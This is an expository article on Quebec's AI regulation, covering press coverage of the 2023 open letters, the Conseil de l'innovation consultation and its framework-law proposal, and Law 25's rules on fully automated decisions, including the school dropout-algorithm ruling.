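# Quebec's French-language press on provincial AI regulation and the Conseil de l'innovation

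## Quebec's institutions, its French-language press and the call for AI rules in spring 2023

Quebec is Canada's mostly French-speaking province, and its largest city, Montreal, is one of the country's main centres of artificial intelligence (AI) research. Between 2021 and 2025 the Quebec government adopted rules on automated decisions, commissioned a public consultation on AI and received a report recommending a framework law, a statute that sets general principles and leaves the details to regulations. The government responded mainly with rules for its own administration. The province's French-language newspapers and broadcasters reported on these steps, and some also published arguments by people who wanted to influence the outcome.

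The consultation originated in a few weeks of spring 2023. The American company OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT the previous November, and two months later it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, according to *ChatGPT, qu'es-tu?* (Houle, 2023), a research note for the library of Quebec's legislature, the National Assembly. Teachers, employers and lawmakers were asking which rules applied to it. In Canada, that depends first on which government has the power to make them.

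### What a province can regulate

The Canadian constitution divides lawmaking between the federal Parliament and the provincial legislatures, and it does not assign AI to either. Jurisdiction depends on the activity in which AI is used. Houle gives competition law and intellectual property as federal examples, and consumer protection and contracts as provincial ones. The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, in *Le cadre de gouvernance de l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), gives a longer list of general laws that can apply to AI. It lists private law, professional liability, administrative law and consumer law as provincial, criminal law and intellectual property as federal, and labour law as both.

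Labour is split between the two levels of government. Ottawa regulates employment in certain industries, including banking and airlines, while the provinces regulate most other workplaces. A program that sorts job applications therefore comes under Quebec's labour rules at a Montreal supermarket and under federal rules at a bank. Health is also split. Quebec runs its hospitals and sets the duties of its doctors, but a company that wants to sell diagnostic software as a medical device needs federal authorisation. Education is a provincial responsibility. In May 2023 two Quebec advisory bodies, one on education and one on the ethics of science and technology, set up a joint expert committee on AI in universities and colleges. The Ministère de l'Économie, de l'Innovation et de l'Énergie announced the committee in *Intelligence artificielle en enseignement supérieur* (2023).

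Quebec and the federal government both legislate on privacy. Quebec has its own statutes for public bodies and for private businesses. It reformed both in 2021 through Law 25, which includes duties for organisations that make fully automated decisions about people. The federal privacy commissioner used separate powers to open an investigation of OpenAI over ChatGPT in April 2023, as the Montreal law firm Langlois recounted in *Legal framework for artificial intelligence* (2023).

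Each government also sets the rules for its own staff. Since 2019, a federal directive on automated decision-making has required federal institutions to assess the risks before they build such a system. The directive does not apply to Quebec ministries. The federal AI bill then before Parliament, part of Bill C-27, would not have closed that gap. Its AI provisions concerned international and interprovincial trade, and Houle concluded that they would protect Quebecers only in part.

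Existing laws still applied to AI in 2023. Langlois pointed out that anyone who causes damage through a faulty use of AI is liable under Quebec's Civil Code, and that the Canadian and Quebec charters of rights cover discrimination by algorithm. The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec agreed, but noted that no court had yet confirmed how these general rules apply to an AI system, which it said created a climate of legal insecurity. The best-known Quebec text written specifically for AI, the Montreal Declaration of 2018, contains ten ethical principles and is not legally binding.

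### The Council, the privacy regulator and two ministries

Four public bodies recur throughout. The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (the Council) is an advisory body created by the government in December 2020. Houle describes its job as encouraging innovation by advising legislators and business people. It has no power to make or enforce rules. In 2023 its director general was Luc Sirois, who was also chief innovator of Quebec. The Council had by then absorbed Forum IA Québec, an organisation for the province's AI sector. In *Le Forum IA Québec se joint au Conseil de l'innovation du Québec*, the release on the merger, the economy minister welcomed the move and described AI as a way to solve social problems and raise business productivity.

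That minister was Pierre Fitzgibbon, who was responsible for the economy, innovation and energy, and for regional development and the Montreal region. His ministry funded much of what it later asked the Council to consider. Its research and innovation strategy set aside $217.2 million over five years for AI-related measures.

Éric Caire headed the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique (MCN), which is responsible for digital technology inside the Quebec administration. He dealt with ministries' and agencies' own use of AI under a 2021–2026 strategy, while Fitzgibbon dealt with companies and laboratories.

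The Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI) regulates privacy and access to government documents. It is the only one of the four that polices private companies' handling of personal data. Since September 2022, for example, any business or public body that builds a database of fingerprints, voiceprints or other biometric measurements has had to disclose it to the CAI at least 60 days before putting it into service.

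### The French-language outlets

*La Presse*, a digital-only Montreal daily, has belonged to a non-profit trust since 2018. It is free to read and funded by advertising and donations. It has a large news staff and publishes columns, editorials and a section for outside contributors. *Le Devoir*, also in Montreal, is an independent daily that depends heavily on subscribers. It gives editorials and essays by academics an unusual amount of space for a paper its size. *Le Journal de Montréal* and *Le Journal de Québec* are tabloids owned by the media and telecommunications company Quebecor. They combine short news stories with columns by many opinion writers.

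Radio-Canada, the French-language arm of the national public broadcaster, gets most of its money from the federal government. It publishes news and analysis but takes no editorial positions. *Le Soleil*, in Quebec City, belongs to a cooperative of regional dailies. Its special section of 11 November 2023, *Intelligence artificielle* (2023), combined a look at university research with contributions from "partners", organisations describing their own experience with the technology. Readers need to distinguish these contributions from news and opinion. *L'actualité*, a current-affairs magazine, and *Les Affaires*, a business publication, are privately owned and run longer features and commentary.

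La Presse Canadienne is the French-language service of The Canadian Press, the national news agency, and despite its name has no part in producing *La Presse*. Newspapers and broadcasters subscribe to it and receive its stories as reporters file them. This lets a regional paper with no reporter at the National Assembly cover a debate there. Its editor can run a story whole, cut it, put a new headline on it or ignore it. The same text may appear in half a dozen places, but it is still one piece of reporting. Two of the agency's French stories from spring 2023 also appeared in English on the CTV News website, each with a line at the bottom giving the date of the French original.

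### The March letter and the meeting of 12 April

Newspapers were reporting calls to regulate AI before any of the famous letters appeared. On 20 March 2023, *La Presse* ran a story by Pierre Saint-Arnaud under a headline about a cry of alarm to regulate AI quickly.

Nine days later the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, among them Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. They asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, though work on existing systems could continue. They wanted companies and academics to use the pause to write shared safety protocols that outside experts could audit. If the laboratories would not agree to the pause,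 the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

Yoshua Bengio was the signatory who mattered most to Quebec. He is a professor at the Université de Montréal, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and the founder of Mila, the Montreal research institute that the university runs with McGill. Mila announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, and *La Presse* named him alongside Musk in its headline the same day.

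The subject reached the National Assembly on 6 April, when Frédéric Beauchemin, a member of the opposition Liberal Party, asked Fitzgibbon a question that ChatGPT had drafted. Fitzgibbon replied that he would meet AI experts the following Wednesday to discuss an ethical framework, and that the opposition parties had been invited. This account comes from a La Presse Canadienne story, which CTV News ran in English as *ChatGPT asks Quebec economy minister a question in parliament* (2023). The agency's reporter also mentioned the pause letter, describing it as a request for a moratorium on "the training of systems", without the limit to systems beyond GPT-4. *Le Devoir* published its own article that day, by Alexandre Robillard, under a headline about Fitzgibbon wanting to prevent AI from going off the rails.

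On Wednesday, 12 April, Fitzgibbon, accompanied by Caire, announced $21 million over three years for Mila to support university research and attract talent. In the release, *Intelligence artificielle (IA)* (Cabinet du ministre de l'Économie, de l'Innovation et de l'Énergie, 2023), he said AI had to be responsible if businesses were to adopt it, and Bengio thanked the government for its confidence. Politicians from several parties then met the experts. Beauchemin was pleased with the visit but unhappy with the format. In *Déclaration du porte-parole de l'opposition officielle en matière d'innovation*, Beauchemin (2023) called for a national public discussion and urged the governing party, the Coalition Avenir Québec, to let Quebecers see and hear what was at stake.

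On the same day, by Houle's dating, the government asked the Council to examine how to regulate AI responsibly and whether the public would accept it. Headlines in two newspapers emphasized different parts of the day's news. Karim Benessaieh's article in *La Presse* was headlined "Comité d'expert et subvention de 21 millions" (expert committee and a $21 million grant). *Le Journal de Québec* headlined Francis Halin's article with a quotation from Fitzgibbon, "Il va y avoir ultimement une législation" (there will ultimately be legislation). A promise of legislation is much bigger news than a committee, and the official announcement two weeks later contained no such promise.

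Some of the criticism in April targeted the debate itself. The media page of CSDC (2023), a Canadian research centre on democratic citizenship, lists a 14 April article by Fenwick McKelvey in *Le Devoir*, whose title translates as "Debates on AI must be based on reality". Five days later, McKelvey published "News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype — not critical voices" in *The Conversation*, a site where academics write for the public.

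### The letter of 19 April in La Presse

Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, and Bengio addressed the second open letter of the season to members of Parliament in Ottawa. Its headline, which began "Il y a urgence à adopter" ("it is urgent to adopt"), named the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, the AI portion of the federal Bill C-27. The letter is easy to misread as an appeal to Quebec because it appeared in a Montreal newspaper during a provincial discussion about AI rules.

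Langlois counts 75 signatories and quotes passages from the letter that match, word for word, an English text already in circulation, so the *La Presse* letter and the English one were evidently two versions of a single appeal. Tech Newsday's *Canadian experts urge Parliament to pass AI law fast* (2023) reproduces much of the English. The signatories wanted the parties to cooperate and pass the bill before the summer. They conceded that the bill could arguably be improved but judged it "directionally sound", and thought that leaving the details to regulations would let the law keep up with the technology. They also argued that an early law would signal to foreign businesses that Canada was the place to buy or build trustworthy AI.

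*Startup executives and researchers sign letter backing Ottawa's proposed AI law* (Hemmadi, 2023), a report for the business news site The Logic, describes who signed the letter and how the list came together. Mila circulated the text, which had 78 signatories when the article was published on 18 April, three more than in later counts. They included the heads of technology companies such as the robotics maker Kinova and the motion-seat maker D-Box, professors from the Université de Montréal and the University of Alberta, partners at the law firm BLG and executives of the American software company ServiceNow. In an email seeking signatures, a Mila executive had promised that the list would include the heads of National Bank and Cirque du Soleil and the Toronto AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, but none of them was on the published version. Mila's spokesperson said that Hinton had withdrawn and that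 the organisers had decided to limit the list to people in the immediate AI field.

According to the same email, the federal innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, was worried about delays to the bill and had asked for support from his AI advisory council, which Bengio co-chaired. Champagne had called an emergency meeting of the council in Montreal on 14 April. The letter was also part of his effort to get the bill through the House of Commons, and it is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general thought, though the signatories may well have believed every word. Bengio had separately told reporters that Ottawa's timetable was far too slow (CTV News, *AI guru Yoshua Bengio says regulation too slow, warns of 'existential' threats*). Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa who sat on the same council, saw the text and did not sign. She agreed that regulation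 was urgent but told Tech Newsday that Parliament was "being asked to sign a blank cheque".

### The mandate of 27 April

Fitzgibbon made the Council's task official on 27 April, eight days after the letter appeared in *La Presse*. That letter cannot have been the origin of the mandate, because Fitzgibbon had already announced the meeting with experts on 6 April, and the newspapers that Houle cites for the Council's new role are dated 12 April. Houle's note came out on 26 April, a day before the official release, so she cannot have taken the date from the release. The March letter is a more likely origin, since Bengio had signed it and it came eight days before the first announcement, but nothing Fitzgibbon said publicly in April shows that it was the reason.

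According to *Encadrement de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (Cabinet du ministre de l'Économie, de l'Innovation et de l'Énergie, 2023), the Council was to coordinate expert groups and hold public forums, publish their results, and possibly deliver recommendations that autumn. The first four group leaders were Rémi Quirion, Quebec's chief scientist; Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin, head of the research centre CIRANO; Julien Billot, head of Scale AI, which funds AI projects in industry; and Sophie Larivière-Mantha, president of the order of engineers. Fitzgibbon said only that the government would decide on the next steps after the consultation. Caire spoke about AI in the public service and the need for social acceptance. On 4 May, the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (2023) confirmed that work would begin that month, with recommendations due by the end of autumn.

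Houle observed that the choice of the Council placed the discussion outside parliamentary activity, unlike Ottawa's bill, and noted that the British Parliament had used special committees for the same purpose. The opposition wanted something closer to the British model. In June the government refused a Liberal request for a parliamentary commission on ChatGPT, at which elected members would have questioned experts. Haroun Bouazzi, of the left-wing party Québec solidaire, called the refusal irresponsible and spoke of lost jobs and risks to democracy. Fitzgibbon replied that the government was already consulting experts, including Bengio, and would make the results public. La Presse Canadienne reported the dispute on 7 June, in a story that appeared in English as CTV News' *There will be no parliamentary commission on ChatGPT in Quebec* (2023). By then the agency was describing the March letter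 as a call for a pause in research on the technology, which was even broader than its version of 6 April and much broader than what Bengio had signed.

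## What Law 25 requires when a decision is fully automated

Quebec had already passed a rule on automated decisions when Fitzgibbon gave the Council its mandate in April 2023. The National Assembly adopted it on 21 September 2021 as part of Bill 64, the *Loi modernisant des dispositions législatives en matière de protection des renseignements personnels* (Éditeur officiel du Québec, 2021), and it came into force on 22 September 2023. The rule appears in almost identical words in section 12.1 of the privacy Act for private businesses and section 65.2 of the Act for public bodies. Both sections apply only to a decision based exclusively on automated processing of personal information.

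Neither section mentions artificial intelligence. They can apply to a few lines of code that reject every applicant below a certain income, but they usually don't apply to a sophisticated AI model that only advises an employee.

### What the CAI asked for in 2020

The CAI had argued against defining AI in the law. In February 2020, four months before the government introduced Bill 64, the CAI published draft principles on AI and privacy and invited comments from industry, researchers and civil society. It summarized the results in *Intelligence artificielle et protection des renseignements personnels* (Commission d'accès à l'information, 2021). It thought a legal definition might be too narrow or too broad, or quickly become outdated. It preferred to regulate particular uses, such as automated decisions and profiling.

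Law 25 follows several of the CAI's principles but gives people less than the CAI proposed. The CAI wanted organisations to tell people, when collecting their information, that software would use it to make a decision. Under Law 25, an organisation can wait until it announces the decision. The CAI also wanted people to be able to demand an explanation of the system's logic and a human review. The law gives them the reasons and main factors behind the decision, and a chance to make their case to someone who can review it.

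Most respondents supported a duty to explain, though several wanted it balanced against trade secrets. They suggested, and the CAI agreed, that an individual might need only a broad outline of how a system reached its result, while the regulator might need the source code and the data used to develop the system.

### From the trigger to the review

The government's guide for public bodies, *Décision fondée exclusivement sur un traitement automatisé de renseignements personnels* (Gouvernement du Québec), uses four questions to determine whether section 65.2 applies: whether there is a decision about an individual, whether it will affect that person, whether it uses personal information, and whether it rests exclusively on automated processing, meaning that no human intervention has a real effect on it. If any answer is no, the section does not apply.

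The statute refers simply to "a decision" and does not include the question about effects, so a court could read the section more broadly than the guide does. In practice the difference may be small, because the guide's examples cover most of the cases people are likely to complain about. They include refusing someone a loan, a grant, a job or admission to a school.

When the section applies, the organisation must tell the person that the decision was fully automated, no later than when it announces the decision. If the person asks, the organisation must also disclose which personal information it used, the reasons for the decision, and the main factors and parameters behind it. The organisation is required to mention the right to have that personal information corrected only to people who ask.

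The person must also have an opportunity to present observations to a staff member who is in a position to review the decision. A staff member who can only relay the result would not be enough. The person does not have to request this opportunity, and the guide tells public bodies to include the staff member's contact details in the first notice. Neither section sets a deadline for the review or requires a written answer.

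Other duties apply whether or not a human was involved. Under section 11 of the private-sector Act, a business that uses personal information to make a decision about someone must ensure the information is accurate and up to date when it makes the decision, and must keep it for at least a year afterwards (Commission d'accès à l'information, 2023). Public bodies that want to automate decisions must first assess the effects on privacy. The guide recommends that they also analyse the algorithm's impact, in particular to avoid bias, but the law does not require this.

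### No right to refuse automation

Neither section 12.1 nor section 65.2 lets a person insist that a human make the initial decision. One respondent to the 2020 consultation had asked for a right to object, at least to high-risk processing. The CAI noted that Bill 64 contained no such right, and neither section included one when adopted.

Law 25's rules on fully automated decisions do not give a person the right to have the decision reversed. The employee who hears the person's observations must be able to change the decision, but may still confirm it.

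Section 166 of the public-sector Act, in Éditeur officiel du Québec's *Loi sur l'accès aux documents des organismes publics* (1982), also lets a person harmed by a public body's decision ask the Superior Court to annul it if it was based on inaccurate personal information, or on information that the body collected or used illegally. This option is open only to someone who has no other recourse. The public body can defeat the request by proving that it would have reached the same decision with corrected information. The provision covers human decisions too, so it is not a remedy specific to automation.

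### One loan application, decided twice

Suppose a woman applies online for a car loan from a Quebec credit union. The lender's software checks her income, debts and payment history, and refuses the loan within seconds, without any employee looking at the file.

Under section 12.1, the credit union must tell her, by the time she receives the refusal, that the decision was fully automated. If she asks, it must also tell her that the main factor was her level of debt and that the software counted a $9,000 loan, which she had paid off in the spring. She can have the record corrected and put her case to an employee with the power to approve the application. The employee may still refuse, perhaps because her income is too low even without the old debt.

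The same software might instead process the same data and display "refuse" on a loan officer's screen. If the officer reads the file, considers the recommendation and turns the applicant down, the decision no longer rests exclusively on automated processing, even though the result is the same. The credit union does not have to tell her about the software, explain the factors under section 12.1 or offer her a review. Section 11 still requires it to use accurate information, and she can still ask to see and correct her file under the Act's general rules, but she may not know that there was a recommendation to ask about.

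A loan officer who clicks "confirm" 200 times a day without opening a file falls between these two cases. Under the guide's definition, that click has no real effect, so the decision remains fully automated. The guide is for public bodies and does not bind a court, but section 12.1 uses the same words, so the credit union would be unwise to rely on the click. An outsider would have a hard time proving what happened, because the lender holds all the evidence that might help, such as how long officers spend on each file and how often they overrule the software.

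### For and against "exclusively"

The main argument for limiting the special duties to fully automated decisions is that when a human has considered an application, someone can already answer for the result. The limit also keeps compliance costs down. Software contributes to many ordinary decisions, and a rule covering all of them would reach businesses that do little more than sort applications. In the CAI's consultation, some respondents warned that heavy obligations could keep smaller companies from benefiting from AI, and others wanted duties to vary with the risk. The CAI replied that Bill 64 already varied them to some extent, since certain obligations applied only to automated decisions or profiling.

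The objection is that a human decision-maker may just follow the machine. An employee with little time and no explanation of a score has good reason to accept it, since anyone who overrules it takes personal responsibility if the loan goes bad. An organisation can also avoid the duties by adding a human step, and the applicant cannot easily check whether that step was genuine. She receives no notice in the cases where the employee's role is most open to doubt.

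Cost is a much stronger objection to the review than to the notice. Giving every rejected applicant access to an employee takes staff. Adding a sentence to a refusal letter saying that software recommended the result costs very little, and would let people ask further questions under the Act's general right of access. Law 25 imposes both duties under the same condition, so an organisation never owes just one of them.

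Some people may be unable to use even a well-drafted notice. Obvia's *Encadrer l'usage de l'IA dans les services publics* (2026), a brief that the Quebec research observatory on AI submitted to the province's ombudsman, warned that people with limited digital skills or in precarious circumstances may have more trouble understanding automated decisions and asserting their rights. This is a problem under Law 25 because the law requires an explanation only when someone asks for it.

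### Which penalties apply

The largest fines under Law 25 do not apply directly to these duties. The private-sector Act has two separate penalty systems. Officials designated by the CAI can impose administrative penalties without going to court, and section 90.1 expressly covers a business that fails to inform someone about a fully automated decision or to let that person present observations. Penal fines are higher but require a prosecution. The list of offences in section 91 does not include breaches of section 12.1 by name, but it does include disobeying a CAI order.

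| | Private business | Public body |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative penalty for failing to inform or to hear observations | Up to $10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None |
| Penal fine for disobeying a CAI order | $15,000 to $25 million, or 4% of worldwide turnover if that is higher | $15,000 to $150,000 |
| Punitive damages for harm caused intentionally or by gross fault | At least $1,000 | At least $1,000 |

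The amounts in the first two rows are for organisations. An individual who runs a business faces an administrative penalty of at most $50,000.

Both Acts also make it an offence to use personal information in breach of the law, and a prosecutor might argue that an automated decision without the required notice is such a use. That argument is weaker against businesses, because section 90.1 of the Act that covers them lists unlawful use and breaches of section 12.1 as separate failings, while section 91 repeats only unlawful use.

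Before imposing an administrative penalty on a business, the CAI must send it a notice of non-compliance and let it respond. The business can also offer a formal undertaking to fix the problem. If the CAI accepts the undertaking and the business fulfills it, the CAI cannot impose an administrative penalty for the conduct it covers. A public body that ignores section 65.2 faces no administrative penalty, so the realistic sanction is an order from the CAI, with a fine if the body disobeys.

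### The school dropout algorithm

On 9 November 2022, ten months before the new sections took effect, the CAI ruled on an AI system in a case about the Centre de services scolaire du Val-des-Cerfs, a public body that runs schools. The regulator had opened the investigation on its own initiative after a newspaper reported that the school body had developed an algorithm to single out certain pupils (Commission d'accès à l'information, 2022).

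The school body built the tool with a consulting firm to find Grade 6 pupils at serious risk of later dropping out. According to a case summary on the legal site Mondaq (2023), a machine-learning system analysed more than 300 types of raw data from a database of pupils' personal information and produced indicators predicting each child's risk.

The CAI's most important finding was that those indicators of a pupil's dropout risk were new personal information, and that producing them counted as collecting it, as the law firm Dentons explained in *Generating information with AI may be considered a collection of personal information*. Privacy law therefore applied to the predictions as it did to a name or a grade, even though the school body had never asked pupils whether they would drop out.

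If a counsellor reads a dropout score and then chooses which pupils to help, section 65.2 does not apply, because a human has made the decision. The rules on collection still apply to the score itself. Section 64 of the public-sector Act prohibits a public body from collecting personal information that it does not need for its functions or programs, so a school must be able to justify producing the score. By the same reasoning, the credit union's recommendation to its loan officer is personal information about the applicant, even though section 12.1 gives her no right to be told about it. Another law firm, BLG, noted in *The CAI rules on the interpretation of new AI requirements* (2022) that the CAI had referred to some Law 25 provisions that were not yet in force, and saw the CAI's decision as an indication of how it might interpret them.

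Schools kept using such tools. Centre de services scolaire du Chemin-du-Roy's *Avis d'information destiné aux parents des élèves du primaire et du secondaire* told parents that every school body in Quebec was using an AI dropout-prevention tool from the education ministry. In September 2024, CSSOB's *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle pour réduire les risques de décrochage scolaire* told parents that the school body's tools might create "new personal information", such as an indicator of dropout risk. This letter repeats the CAI's 2022 reasoning and gives families information that section 65.2 alone would not have required.

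### Enforcement and the CAI's 2026 proposals

Neither section requires an organisation to report its automated decisions to the CAI. The regulator has to learn about them another way, such as through a complaint, an inspection or, as at Val-des-Cerfs, a newspaper article. It can investigate on its own initiative and demand documents. Since September 2023, people have also been able to complain about a business anonymously, but someone who never received the required notice may not know there is anything to complain about.

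The CAI also considers itself short of staff. *Transparence et vie privée* (Commission d'accès à l'information, 2026), the abridged version of its five-year report, lists a 2026–2027 budget of $12.2 million, up from $8.3 million in 2021–2022. The CAI's authorised staff had grown from 73 full-time positions to 92. It judged the increase too small for the work that Law 25 and later statutes had added.

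On 6 May 2026, the Commission d'accès à l'information (2026) announced the results of an investigation of OpenAI that it conducted with other privacy authorities. Its president, Lise Girard, said that innovation alone could not justify infringing fundamental rights. The Commission's most prominent recent AI case is a poor guide to how it will enforce section 12.1. Unlike a system that refuses a loan, a chatbot that answers questions does not normally make a decision about the person using it.

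The five-year report contains 74 recommendations, several of which concern automated decisions. The CAI wants any privacy assessment of an AI system designed to make automated decisions about people to include an analysis of the algorithm's impact. It made much the same request in 2020, asking that the analysis cover all fundamental rights. For public bodies, it also wants a central register of algorithms and binding rules on what they must publish about each AI system they use or plan to use.

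Other recommendations would add the reasoning of the Val-des-Cerfs decision to the statutes. The law would state that inferring personal information counts as collecting it, and organisations would have to tell people about inferences as they do about other collection. Algorithmic inferences about a child under 14 would require a parent's consent unless they were clearly for the child's benefit. Schools would presumably invoke that exception for dropout scores, but a parent worried about their child being labelled might well disagree.

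These changes would help the woman whose loan officer relied on a software recommendation, because the duty to inform her would depend on the creation of the score, whoever made the final decision. The CAI did not propose removing "exclusively" from sections 12.1 and 65.2 or adding a right to refuse automation. It asked the government to consider explicit bans on some uses of personal information, as part of a wider public discussion about the future of privacy law. A parliamentary committee is to study the report and hear from interested groups, according to the accompanying release (Commission d'accès à l'information, 2026).

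## The 2023 consultation and the proposal for a framework law

Fitzgibbon gave the Council its mandate in April 2023. Its consultation on what else Quebec should regulate began in May and was still under way in September, when Law 25's duties on fully automated decisions took effect. The Council delivered its report in January 2024, after the autumn deadline, and made it public on 5 February. Its first recommendation was a framework law on AI that would apply to companies, public bodies and individuals.

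### How the Council gathered opinions

The Council and the economy ministry chose six themes: the governance of AI, public investment in research and business, the state's own use of AI, work and employment, other effects on society, and Quebec's role in international rules. The Council then recruited 15 co-leads, two or three for each theme, and named them in its *Rapport d'activités final* (Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, 2024). Sophie Larivière-Mantha of the order of engineers co-led the governance theme with Anne-Sophie Hulin, a law professor at the Université de Sherbrooke. Éric Gingras of the union federation Centrale des syndicats du Québec co-led the theme on work with Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin. Valérie Pisano of Mila co-led the international theme with Catherine Régis, who had signed the April letter to Parliament.

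Rémi Quirion, Julien Billot and Luc Vinet led the theme on public investment. Quirion and Billot ran funding bodies, and Vinet represented IVADO, a Montreal consortium for AI research and training. They knew the subject well, but their organisations also stood to benefit from public investment, so the report's call for more money for research and business was unsurprising.

Nearly 250 people took part in workshops, discussion groups and interviews between May and October. The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec and the co-leads invited them for their technical or social expertise. Conseil staff also met more than a dozen ministries, seven of which supplied lists of their AI reports and projects. The staff wrote five background papers for the discussions. In the one on existing law, the Conseil described the rules on AI as fragmented and incomplete.

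Anyone else could answer an online questionnaire from 8 June to 14 July. Luc Sirois promoted it in an open letter in *La Presse*, and the Council bought digital advertising there and in *Le Devoir*. By the Council's count, the appeal appeared in front of readers or users about 586,000 times. This led to 6,300 visits to the web page and 601 submissions, of which the Council kept 422 after removing duplicates, incomplete answers and false names. The activity report describes the appeal as widely circulated in the media, but the letter and advertisements were the Council's own publicity, not press coverage.

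The public forum took place in Montreal on 2 November. Nearly 1,500 people registered and about 250 came in person. The final report counts all the registrants as participants, which may overstate participation. The forum opened with a fable written by ChatGPT in the style of La Fontaine, in which an owl who recommends prudence prevails over a fox who wants no rules for technology. Experts then presented preliminary recommendations for each theme and took questions, and people could comment through an online chat and a digital wall. By that stage, the working groups had largely formed the proposals the public was responding to.

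Council staff turned all this into recommendations in working sessions with the co-leads. The activity report describes synthesis, with no vote or stated rule for settling disagreements. Any consensus mentioned in the final report therefore reflects the staff's and co-leads' judgement of what they heard.

### What 422 answers can show

According to the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Analyse des contributions publiques* (2023), 68% of questionnaire respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on their lives within five years, and 21% expected a negative one. Even so, between 80% and 85% rated each proposed government action as urgent or very urgent, except promoting studies in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, which 55% rated that way.

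When asked how to reduce risk, 52.4% of respondents wanted the government to identify risky applications and regulate them by severity, without banning them completely. The Council later proposed something similar, although its framework law would ban some uses outright. Regulation by level of risk had less support when the Council asked which general approach Quebec should take. The most common choice, at 34.8%, was legal liability for AI applications. The two results are compatible, since many respondents added that the approaches could be combined, but they do not amount to a mandate for one particular kind of law.

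The sample was very unlike Quebec's population. University graduates made up 89% of respondents, compared with 34% of the general population, and 82% called themselves specialists, including 29% who said they specialised in AI. The number of responses from artists jumped after SODEC, the province's cultural funding agency, forwarded the invitation. Nobody verified respondents' identities. The Council said the results did not reflect public opinion. It also called the general optimism unexpected given the public debate, although it was fairly predictable with so many AI specialists responding.

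A self-selected sample like this is good for collecting arguments, and the Council received nearly 100,000 words of them. Comparisons between the same people's answers are also more useful than the raw percentages. Between 78% and 82% were comfortable with massive use of AI in transport, energy and natural resources, compared with 36% to 56% for education, media, the arts, immigration and justice. An excess of AI enthusiasts would presumably raise both sets of numbers, so it does not easily explain the gap. The size of the gap among Quebecers in general is unknown.

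### A framework law that grades uses by risk

The report's main authors, Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy (2024), in *Prêt pour l'IA*, set out 12 priority recommendations and 25 complementary ones. The first, RP-1, asks the government to begin work without delay on a framework law dedicated to AI. (One passage in the governance chapter mistakenly prints the recommendation on labour law under that number, which must have puzzled a few readers.)

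They argue that a new law is needed because general law handles some problems badly. Someone who suspects that an algorithm is discriminatory may be unable to prove it because the system is complex and opaque. If a professional relies on an AI tool that turns out to be wrong, it may be unclear whether the professional, the developer or the employer is liable. The framework law would set principles to guide how courts and regulators apply existing law, rather than resolve each of these problems itself. Regulations would add minimum standards, risk assessments, inspections and penalties.

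The law would cover public bodies, private organisations and individuals that develop, distribute or use AI systems. Its main principle would be to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The report suggests four levels of risk, similar to those in the European Union's AI law.

| Level of risk | Examples in the report | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Surveillance of a population; manipulation of children; scoring citizens on their behaviour | Ban |
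| High | Biometric identification in sectors such as aviation or health; managing infrastructure | Binding requirements |
| Limited | An online chatbot serving customers | Minimum transparency |
| Minimal or none | Restaurant reservations; sorting products on an assembly line | No particular control |

These examples omit loans and job applications, though they are among the most familiar cases under Law 25. Regulators would have to decide how to classify them, and Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy admit that classifying risks will be difficult and that the whole framework depends on doing it well. Penalties would also vary, to deter a web giant without discouraging a start-up from opening in Quebec.

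The report treats transparency as a priority and gives one example of how a law could apply it. Everyone would have a right to be told explicitly when they are interacting with an AI system in a service from a business or public body. This would go beyond Law 25, which requires notice only when a decision is exclusively automated. A customer asking a chatbot about opening hours, for example, would have to be told it was a chatbot. But the right might not help a loan applicant whose loan officer follows a software recommendation, because only the officer interacts with the software. That case would need one of the other transparency requirements, general or sector-specific, that the report leaves room for.

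Regulating by use works poorly for models with many uses. The same language model can write a poem, screen job applicants or help plan a cyberattack, so it does not fit in a single row of the table. The report therefore makes an exception for "foundation" models, which developers train on huge quantities of data and others adapt to many tasks, and for any future system that might reach general intelligence. It suggests that prudence could require specific rules for them "to avoid a loss of control". The governance group's own report (Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, 2024) also treats generative AI and high-capacity systems as exceptions.

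The proposal is least developed on the most powerful AI systems. The final report covers them in one box and sets no threshold for deciding which models qualify and no duties for their developers, so a government that wanted to regulate them would have had to work out nearly everything itself. The examples were also already old. GPT-3 dated from 2020, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 ten months before the Council delivered its report.

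### An authority independent of the government

Under RP-2, an authority independent of the executive would apply the law. It would inspect organisations, certify systems, handle complaints, impose administrative penalties and draft regulations. It would also follow technical developments, inform the public and help companies comply. The Council did not decide whether this should be a new body or an existing one. It noted that Spain had created an AI agency in August 2023, while France was considering giving the role to its privacy regulator.

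The report offers two Quebec models. The first is the Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF), the province's financial regulator, which shows how a specialised body can exercise wide powers. It applies many statutes on subjects such as insurance, securities and credit assessment, and several of them let it make regulations. The second is the Professional Code, under which the Office des professions oversees professional regulation. The Code is a framework law that works alongside 25 statutes on particular professions, and it shows how general principles can coexist with detailed rules. Both models cover people and firms that are fairly easy to identify, whereas an AI authority might have to deal with any hospital, shop or farm that installs AI software.

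For that reason the Council wanted the authority to work through existing regulators, coordinating them and helping them update their rules. This would be complicated because a single case can involve several regulators. The refused car loan would involve the CAI because the decision was automated, the AMF because the lender is a credit union, and the human rights commission if there were any sign of discrimination. The report proposes that the new authority lead their work on AI, but does not specify how much power it would have over them or what budget it would need.

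Giving an unelected body the power to write rules also raises a democratic problem. Teresa Scassa's objection that the federal bill was a "blank cheque" would apply to a Quebec framework law too. In response to this problem, the Council proposed requiring consultation on every draft regulation, reviewing the authority's mandate periodically and creating a permanent forum where the AI sector, regulators and civil society could meet. These safeguards are sensible, but elected members would still vote on the law before knowing most of what it required. The Council accepted this so that the authority could act quickly, reclassifying a system as its capabilities grew without waiting for a new statute.

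### Work, research and severe risks

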